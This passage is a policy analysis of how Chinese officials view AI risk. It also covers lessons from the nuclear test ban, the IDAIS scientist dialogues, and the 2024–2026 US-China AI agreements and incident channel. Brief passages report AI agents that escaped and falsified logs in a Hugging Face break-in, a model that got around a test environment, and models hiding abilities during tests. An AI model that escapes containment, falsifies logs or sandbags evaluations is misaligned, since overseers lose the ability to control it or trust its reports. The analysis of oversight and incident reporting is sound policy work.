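Later coverage focused more on the rogue agents. On 29 August, Science and Technology Daily published a report that drew heavily on the investigations into the attack and repeated OpenAI's description of it as a "warning", according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident*. In September, a senior CAC official and the drafters of the 2026 safety framework both warned of such escapes. A British finding in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around a test environment suggested that Chinese models might cause similar trouble.

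The incidents worried officials in different ways, depending largely on their jobs. The security minister became more worried about American models in hostile hands, while the CAC's technical staff worried more about models that nobody controls. The CAC published both views, running Chen's article in its journal, *China Cyberspace*, the day before the framework came out.

The CAC had been concerned about loss of control since 2024, so the incidents seem mainly to have changed its view of the timing. Chen's concern may be the more influential of the two, because spending on cyber defence is easier to justify than restricting a Chinese laboratory. Nobody outside the leadership knows which view Xi finds more convincing. The Los Angeles Times quotes an unnamed American official who thought Xi's remarks in Washington reflected growing Chinese doubt that either government could contain AI. However,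 the official may have wanted the talks to look worthwhile.

### Winning over developing countries

China also wants other countries to see it as a responsible leader in AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries and will be based in the city. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. According to Khaliq, Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and warned against creating a "new historical injustice" by leaving countries behind.

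This ambition gives officials a reason to take safety seriously, or at least to talk about it. Governments that run hospitals and power grids on Chinese AI will want to know that it is safe, and a disaster abroad involving a Chinese model would hurt sales and China's reputation. Chinese leaders also want a say in the rules. The summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session, in Bishop's translation, calls for helping developing countries and for closer international coordination on "governance rules, and technical standards".

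The same ambition makes it harder to restrict anything. China offers poorer countries access to technology that America keeps to itself. In his article Chen called AI an "international public good" that could close the "intelligence gap", and he criticised foreign export controls and closed-source systems. If Beijing then withheld a powerful Chinese model as too dangerous to release, it would be doing roughly what it accuses Washington of. The benefits Xi announced in Shanghai were training, cooperation and open-source technology, so members have little reason so far to demand that Chinese laboratories slow down.

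### Which framings officials repeat, and which they attack

Officials' public reactions to the main ways of presenting AI risk differ widely:

| Framing | Reaction in Beijing |
|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Xi repeats it, including at the White House |
| Safeguards must keep up with faster progress | The Foreign Ministry used it to answer the extinction warnings |
| AI makes cyberattacks on infrastructure easier | Chen agrees, and names American models as the threat |
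| AI risk is a global problem that needs rules for all countries | Xi and Guo both endorse it, with a leading role for the United Nations |
| Democracies need a bigger lead so that they can slow down safely | The Global Times calls it a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry calls it fearmongering |
| Every laboratory should slow down | No leader has endorsed it |

The framings that officials accept do not require China to slow down or lose standing. Some fit the development doctrine very well because they present safety as something to build, such as a monitoring system or a better test, which officials can fund without slowing anyone down. This makes officials' agreement hard to interpret. They may repeat the idea of human control because they find it convincing, or because it has required so little of them.

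The policy attached to a warning seems to matter more than its wording, and calls to keep chips from China draw the strongest objections.

The cyberattack framing is the hardest to judge. It persuades the security establishment, refers to existing models, and doesn't require officials to believe in AGI. But the most natural response to it is to build stronger Chinese AI for defence, so officials can accept the argument and still speed up the race.

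## Can foreign warnings change minds in Beijing?

Chinese officials resent warnings from an American company that also wants to cut off China's chips. But foreign scientists and politicians have tried friendlier approaches, such as joint statements with Chinese colleagues and visits to leaders. So far these have had a more visible effect on Chinese researchers than on the leadership. The history of nuclear testing is the best guide to what they might achieve, since China accepted a limit on tests that constrained its own weapons programme.

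### Weapons scientists meet

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Chinese and American weapons scientists came to know each other. Hecker's account is well informed, because he directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. It is not neutral, because he still favours cooperation.

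The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai. In the early 1980s he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to tour Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew's hosts asked for help with electronic locks that keep anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. American officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help.

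In June 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later five Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes, though their hosts knew that three of the visitors had links to American intelligence analysis. Information from such visits later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

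Hecker went to China twice in 1994. In March, Du Xiangwan, a senior figure in the weapons programme, told him that China would certainly sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, but only after a few more tests of its own. In October, China conducted one of those tests without telling Hecker's group, which was visiting the main weapons institute at the time.

### Why China signed the test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, from January 1994 to August 1996. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China signed second, after the United States. According to Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, this was the first multilateral treaty in which China accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities.

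By then China had a small community of arms control specialists. Du had taken part in Pugwash, an international network of scientists who try to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Hecker met Sun Xiangli, then a master's student, in 1994. Sun later spent time at Stanford and now directs arms control research at a centre of China's weapons academy. But the Foreign Ministry only set up its arms control department in 1997, so the community grew partly because of the treaties.

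The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in a January 1996 article whether changes in Chinese arms control policy came from learning or adaptation. Leaders learn when they change their beliefs about the danger or their own interests, and adapt when they keep their old beliefs but change course because pressure has made the old policy too hard to maintain. Learning is close to persuasion in the strict sense and should last longer, because a government that has only adapted can change back once the pressure stops.

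Plenty of evidence points to adaptation. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grant aid in protest at a Chinese test in 1995, and China's Central Asian neighbours had complained about environmental damage. In July 1996 China announced that it would stop, and said it was doing so partly in response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Japan then opened talks on about $5.3 billion in loans. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had also put great pressure on China.

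China also gave up less by signing the treaty because it had tested first. Hecker, drawing on a recent book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, reports that China's last tests helped it develop lighter and safer warheads. A sceptic argued in The Japan Times (*Chinese nuclear threat is real*, 1999) that Beijing had signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it stop testing.

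Signing the treaty was still a sacrifice for China. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a paper from Stanford's security centre, concludes that the treaty would constrain China more than the other nuclear powers. China had carried out about 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. Gill and Medeiros report that China's leaders signed despite deep reservations among their military scientists.

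In October 1994, some of those scientists told Hecker that they were planning to maintain their weapons without testing, much as the Americans were. People who believe they can keep an arsenal reliable without further explosions see an arms race differently. American contacts probably helped the Chinese scientists learn this approach, though they had also followed French and Russian work and had begun to cooperate with Russian weapons institutes.

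Du made his prediction more than a year before Japan suspended its aid, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on pressure. The official exchange programme between the laboratories is no easier to credit, because it held its first workshops only in 1996. On balance, adaptation explains the leaders' decision better, though what the scientists had learned probably made the decision easier to accept.

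### How spying allegations ended the exchanges

Washington had approved the laboratory exchanges in July 1994 but restricted them mainly to preventing proliferation and protecting nuclear materials. In June 1998 the two sides showed Chinese officials in Beijing how to combine technologies for guarding and tracking such materials. Hecker hoped this work would build enough trust for cooperation on the safety of the weapons themselves.

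The Cox Report, which a US House committee completed in January 1999, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him.

The allegations had some basis. A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had used the information in its own designs instead of copying American warheads, and it recommended a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, which could be valuable. Di Capua (1999), a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the exchanges in *The Cox Report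 and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, writing in the abstract that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start.

Congress and American agencies discouraged further contact, and Beijing broke off relations with the laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would agree only to "legal". Work on civilian nuclear security resumed, but the weapons laboratories never restored their old relationship.

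American accusations of distillation by Chinese AI companies could do similar damage. Chinese participants' reputations are also at risk. After the Cox Report, Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker that even some of their relatives and friends seemed to believe their achievements were stolen.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent in AI to these exchanges is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The participants issue a joint statement at each meeting.

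| Meeting | Date | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements; proof from developers that their systems are safe |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety checks against deception; red lines that others can verify |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

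In Beijing, the participants called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, the former vice-minister. According to the IDAIS website, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed.

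The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". It does not name the officials, and polite hosts rarely criticise a foreign guest's proposal.

No Chinese government document is publicly known to have adopted the red lines as prohibitions. The phrase "always under human control" can't have come from the dialogues, because Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used it almost two weeks before the first meeting. The 2024 safety framework, which came out six months after the Beijing meeting, mentions AI that copies itself, but as a risk to manage, and its drafters could have found the idea in published research.

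China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The plan's safety measures, as summarised in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), include shared testing platforms and the exchange of information about threats, but no red lines. The government had probably finished most of the text before the scientists met.

The dialogues seem to have had more influence below the level of government policy. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed yellow and red lines for AI. His laboratory's 2025 framework covers most of the dangers in the Beijing statement. Researchers from the laboratory signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai.

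The participants in Venice also discussed early-warning thresholds and AI safety institutes. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all signed the Venice statement. Five months later CnAISDA, the association they helped to found, called for early-warning thresholds in the document it presented in Paris. The dialogues are a plausible source for that idea, but CnAISDA's founders read the same literature as their foreign colleagues and could have found it there.

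Chinese experts also influenced foreign ones. The Venice participants called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that Xue and his co-authors had used in a report in Shanghai two months earlier. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the Venice statement, which calls for requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines like those agreed in Beijing.

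The London declaration focuses on dangers that officials already take seriously. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warn that people with little technical skill could acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They mention loss of control as a broader future challenge. This order of priorities may make China's security ministry more receptive.

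### Visits to China's leaders

Elon Musk visited China in May and June 2023 and met several ministers. That July he told two members of the US Congress, in a conversation broadcast on Twitter, that he had warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, could end up in charge of China. He thought the argument had got through to them.

Musk is the source for both what he said and how the officials reacted. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, which gives officials a good reason to be polite to him. He also said in June that, as he understood from his conversations, China would start regulating AI. But the internet regulator had published its draft rules on generative AI in April, before he arrived. His argument appeals directly to the Party's fear of losing power, yet the security minister's 2026 list of AI dangers left out an AI that acts on its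 own goals.

Henry Kissinger, who had written about the dangers of AI for years, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, aged 100. He may well have raised the subject, but the official Chinese summary of the meeting dealt with US-China relations. That October, he and Graham Allison of Harvard published an essay urging the two countries to begin talks on AI arms control. It came out only days before Xi announced his AI initiative, too late to have had much influence on it. A private conversation about AI in July could have had some influence, but the initiative's line on human control had already appeared in Chinese.

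Hinton's visit in July 2025 is better documented. He, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", a standard phrase. Hinton also told a vice-minister of science that AI "must remain under human control". Concordia AI thinks he probably discussed loss of control with both officials, because he talked about it so much in public that week, but the official summaries don't specify which risks came up.

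### The Sanders panel and private talks

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI's existential threat, with Xue and Zeng among the speakers. This time Chinese experts were warning an American audience. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Xue complained that existing international agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well.

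Duff found a prominent Chinese commentary on the event, republished on several sites, that stressed Sanders's fears and his idea of a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. Such coverage could reduce suspicion, since it shows an American politician proposing limits for both countries. But Chinese officials know that Sanders does not speak for the administration.

Most exchanges are less public. In Track 2 dialogue, experts without official authority meet to discuss subjects their governments find difficult. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warnings and crises caused by advanced AI. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. People speak more freely under that rule, but it also leaves outsiders almost no way to find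 out whether anyone changed their mind.

Such contacts continued in 2026. The head of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, led a delegation to Tsinghua in March. In May, Singapore hosted an international exchange on AI safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists participants from Huawei and Fudan University.

Duff suggests that these talks no longer need to spend much time explaining the basic dangers and can move on to practical proposals. That is probably right for the experts taking part, but they then have the harder task of explaining the proposals to officials who have not spent years on the subject.

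Private talks can also survive a political crisis. The Stanford professor John Lewis kept meeting Chinese nuclear scientists after the Cox Report, while the American laboratories could not. He later helped Hecker arrange a meeting in Beijing with the former head of the weapons academy.

### Why a test ban was easier

In the nuclear case, China's weapons scientists worked for the state, and the leadership could ask them directly whether the country could manage without further tests. In AI, the people who warn of catastrophe are mostly professors, while companies build the most capable models. Some executives have signed IDAIS statements, but the first four list nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba as a signatory. An official who wants to know how much a limit would harm China would need to ask those companies, which have a strong incentive to say the harm would be great.

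China could also judge more easily what it would give up under a test ban. Its scientists knew roughly which warheads they wanted, so they could finish a short series of tests and then stop. An AI laboratory has no comparable stopping point, because each new model brings commercial and military advantages and makes the next easier to build. The nuclear history suggests that Beijing would be more willing to accept a limit on AI capabilities once Chinese models had caught up, but by then the limit might be too high to prevent the danger.

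Nuclear scientists also had more time. Eight years passed between the 1988 visit to Los Alamos and China's signature, and the first scientific contacts had begun ten years before that visit. IDAIS is only three years old. If AI systems are close to improving themselves without much human help, the participants may not have another five years to build similar relationships.

Finally, governments agreed on what they were banning, and nobody doubted that nuclear weapons worked or were dangerous. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so distant instruments can detect it, though the method isn't perfect. Outsiders counted one Chinese test in June 1996, but Hecker is convinced by Zhang's evidence that China set off two devices at once.

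AI researchers have no equally simple measurement. A model may hide its abilities during a test, and experts disagree about which result should stop a release. A shared test would do more than another joint statement to make foreign warnings persuasive, because Chinese officials could have their own scientists run it on Chinese models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has taken a first step by using British testing software.

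### Do the dialogues only gather people who already agree?

Yao and Xue wrote about human extinction with Hinton and Bengio before the first IDAIS meeting, and Zeng had already signed a letter calling for a pause. Their signatures on the IDAIS statements are therefore weak evidence that the dialogues persuade anyone. Organisers choose whom to invite, and experts who dismiss the subject are unlikely to spend several days drafting a statement about it.

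Supporters usually reply that the meetings are useful even if they change nobody's mind, because they give sympathetic experts better arguments and shared proposals to take back to their governments. CnAISDA's origins give this some support, since its founders used foreign examples to argue for a Chinese institute. Chinese weapons scientists, too, wanted to learn how others managed nuclear weapons, though they did not need Americans to convince them that the weapons were dangerous.

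The signatories are also more varied than the objection suggests. Huang Tiejun, who signed in Beijing, opposes slowing the development of AI's abilities. Zhang Peng also signed, and his company, Zhipu, wants to build AGI. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments two months after he signed, but its later plan for a "fully self-training" model is hard to reconcile with a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously.

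Concern has also spread to people who did not sign. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, told the Shanghai conference three months later that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before. Hinton and Bengio addressed the same forum, but it isn't clear whether Zheng got the idea from them, from other Chinese scientists or from the research itself.

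The most useful signatures for policy may be those of two employees of the think-tank CAICT. They signed the Shanghai statement in 2025, seven months before CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark.

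## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI risk?

By 21 November 2026 the United States and China had agreed on one statement about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. None of these limits what a company in either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping recognised the need for official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry, the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs office.

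The Chinese side included four agencies that work on AI policy, so Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* slightly oversimplifies when it calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. But the agencies only supported the Foreign Ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Asia Society adds that the ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, although the ministry's arms control department coordinates AI diplomacy. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

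The Geneva talks produced no agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, calls the results of the official talks "modest".

When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because separate talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security could divide China from Russia. Before the 2026 dialogue began, the Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

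Both sides probably gave up very little in the Lima statement, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch nuclear weapons. The statement also covers only the final decision to launch, so a commander could follow it and still rely on an AI system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. The Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

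### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, says that alarm over Mythos in both capitals led officials to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. It also quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's dialogue and found them uninterested. So American officials, at least, were not persuaded by argument in early 2025 but became willing to talk after Mythos alarmed them in 2026.

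Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on the subject. The first meeting came four months later. Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, did not expect it to solve any major problem. He predicted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

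Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026) ("China and the US agree to set up an AI dialogue"). Bessent said the next day that the United States had proposed the system, the Los Angeles Times reported.

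Since Geneva, both governments have moved the AI talks from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. The negotiators have better access to the two presidents, but they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could delay the AI talks.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as reported by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* and Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

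| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
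| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the disputed name, the two texts are almost the same in substance. They require the two sides to talk and set up a channel, but not to disclose any test results or change how anyone develops AI.

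According to Beijing's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could help if an AI system caused a military scare.

The Chinese list does not include human control, even though Xi had raised it twice at the White House. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* says both leaders agreed on it. Beijing would have had strong reason to publish such an agreement if Trump had made one, so Mint probably mistook Xi's position for a joint one.

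### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Reports of what they agreed on AI vary a great deal, depending on who is speaking:

| Claim | Where it comes from | Confirmation by the other government |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi, in the official Chinese account | None in writing, though Trump's remarks the next day were similar |
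| The two presidents will set up "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference on 20 November | None |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions | Bessent, on television on 20 November | None |
| The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" | Press reports | No official text from either side |

The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and attributes it to Xi alone. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship, but Xinhua does not say whether it will cover AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cited this account as evidence that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, a stronger claim than Xinhua's English text supports. Washington had not yet published its own account.

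Trump said at the White House the next day that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

BigGo Finance published *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) the day before Trump spoke. "Minimum" suggests that negotiators had agreed on a short list of basic rules, but nothing either government has released supports that.

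Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi agreed to involve humans in military AI decisions would matter most if it were true, but he gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broad version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The narrow version is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would allow a person to order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets.

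Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. That statement took over a year to negotiate, and the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi may have agreed informally but preferred not to bind his armed forces in public. Or he may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have taken it to include weapons. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is safer to treat it as an American account of a private conversation.

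### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

Washington and Beijing have held at least one round of the dialogue if the New York talks count, and both governments' references to the "next" exchange suggest that they do. But trade officials led those talks. Neither government has announced a working session, which would bring together people who test or regulate AI models.

Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices would be more useful than the exchange of views promised in September, since each side would have to explain how its tests work. Officials may have begun doing this privately in Shenzhen,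 or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange.

The silence is more significant because the same governments did publicise progress on trade. Ng reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government has named the office that would send or receive a warning.

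### What an incident channel needs

The main purpose of the channel would be to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent at an American laboratory escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China's security services would see an intrusion from American servers. Washington could use the channel to tell them promptly that nobody had ordered the intrusion and to help them stop it.

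Before anyone could send that message, the laboratory would have to notice what its agent had done. This could be difficult, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The laboratory would then have to tell its government, an official would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to understand the warning and pass it to the hospital.

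Triolo covers most of these steps in an interview with the American broadcaster VOA. He says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Each would probably also need technical staff, who he suggests could work through existing safety institutes or new regulators.

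Using existing institutes would be difficult in China. CnAISDA had no visible staff of its own in mid-2025, and whoever received a warning might lack the authority to make other agencies act on it.

The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

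A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test if it crossed the border, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would give each government early warnings, along with many about minor events. A high threshold is easier to accept because companies and governments would have to admit fewer mistakes, but the warning might arrive after the damage.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems better suited to accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it. But a government reporting an accident would still have to persuade a suspicious recipient that it wasn't deliberate. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

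A warning can also reveal secrets. To explain how an AI agent got into a network, a government may have to describe a software flaw that the other side could exploit, or reveal what its best model can do. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think-tank, said before the September summit that a hotline was its most likely result. He told the Los Angeles Times that the hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

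### Who wanted limits?

In their public statements during 2026, Xi sounded much keener on controlling AI than Trump did. At the White House on 24 September, Xi put AI first among the subjects the two countries needed to discuss. He said both had the "capability and responsibility" to manage it well and keep it under human control. In his post before the meeting, Trump rejected any change and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seemed to mean that Justice Department prosecutors could deal with any harm after it happened.

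Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

The mechanism with the clearest practical use, a notification system, came from Washington. American officials were looking for an emergency channel in May, and Bessent proposed the system in September. Xi's proposals were broader and required less. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he suggested that the two countries exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and work together against its misuse.

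Foreign Minister Wang Yi mentioned only the dialogue and the prevention of "misuse and abuse" when he summarised the September summit, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Governments can agree to prevent misuse, which is harm that people cause with AI, without accepting limits on how powerful their own models become.

Beijing has not endorsed a slowdown either. Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at the state-security think-tank CICIR, explained why in an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("The Washington meeting outlines how China and the US can coexist on AI"). Li (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither country will pause alone, because each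 fears losing ground in computing power, military AI and technical standards.

Li proposes a system of risk warnings and incident reports, with red lines for highly dangerous behaviour. Li also asks whether China and the United States can find a way to control the pace of development together (共同控制發展節奏). This suggests that advisers close to the security ministry can discuss a joint slowdown in public, but Xi did not raise one in his published remarks in Washington or Shenzhen.

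By November Trump's language had moved closer to Xi's. KJZZ links the guardrails announcement to a series of US technology outages that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He may want protection against shared accidents while still trying to win, and an incident channel would serve both aims.

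According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Trump's "joint guardrails" are only a phrase so far, but if they became real rules, McGuire would have been too pessimistic.

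### The chip rule of 16 November

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to rent time on chips they could not import. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had curtailed remote access. Chinese companies can still apply to buy Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, but he said they had ordered few.

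China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule probably deepened Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department helped draft the chip curbs. He calls American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the Global Times, concludes that Washington wants both to manage the risks jointly and to keep its advantage.

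The summit went ahead despite the rule. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and called for cooperation on AI safety. According to the Straits Times article on the chip dispute, Beijing knows that divisions within the American administration are driving the curbs, and hopes that good relations with Trump will prevent more of them. If so, Xi had a reason to talk about AI safety in Shenzhen whether or not he was worried about losing control of the technology.

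Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Unresolved issues for that meeting include $30 billion of tariff cuts on each side and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. A broader agreement on AI at the G20 looks unlikely because the United States, as host, has asked the group not to govern the technology.

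## How much shared concern would an agreement need?

No agreement between Washington and Beijing so far obliges either to hold back an AI model. A treaty that did would require both governments to give up something they value, and each would depend on a rival to keep its side. A simple game-theory model gives a rough idea of how much they would need to fear AI before they signed.

### Racing or restraint

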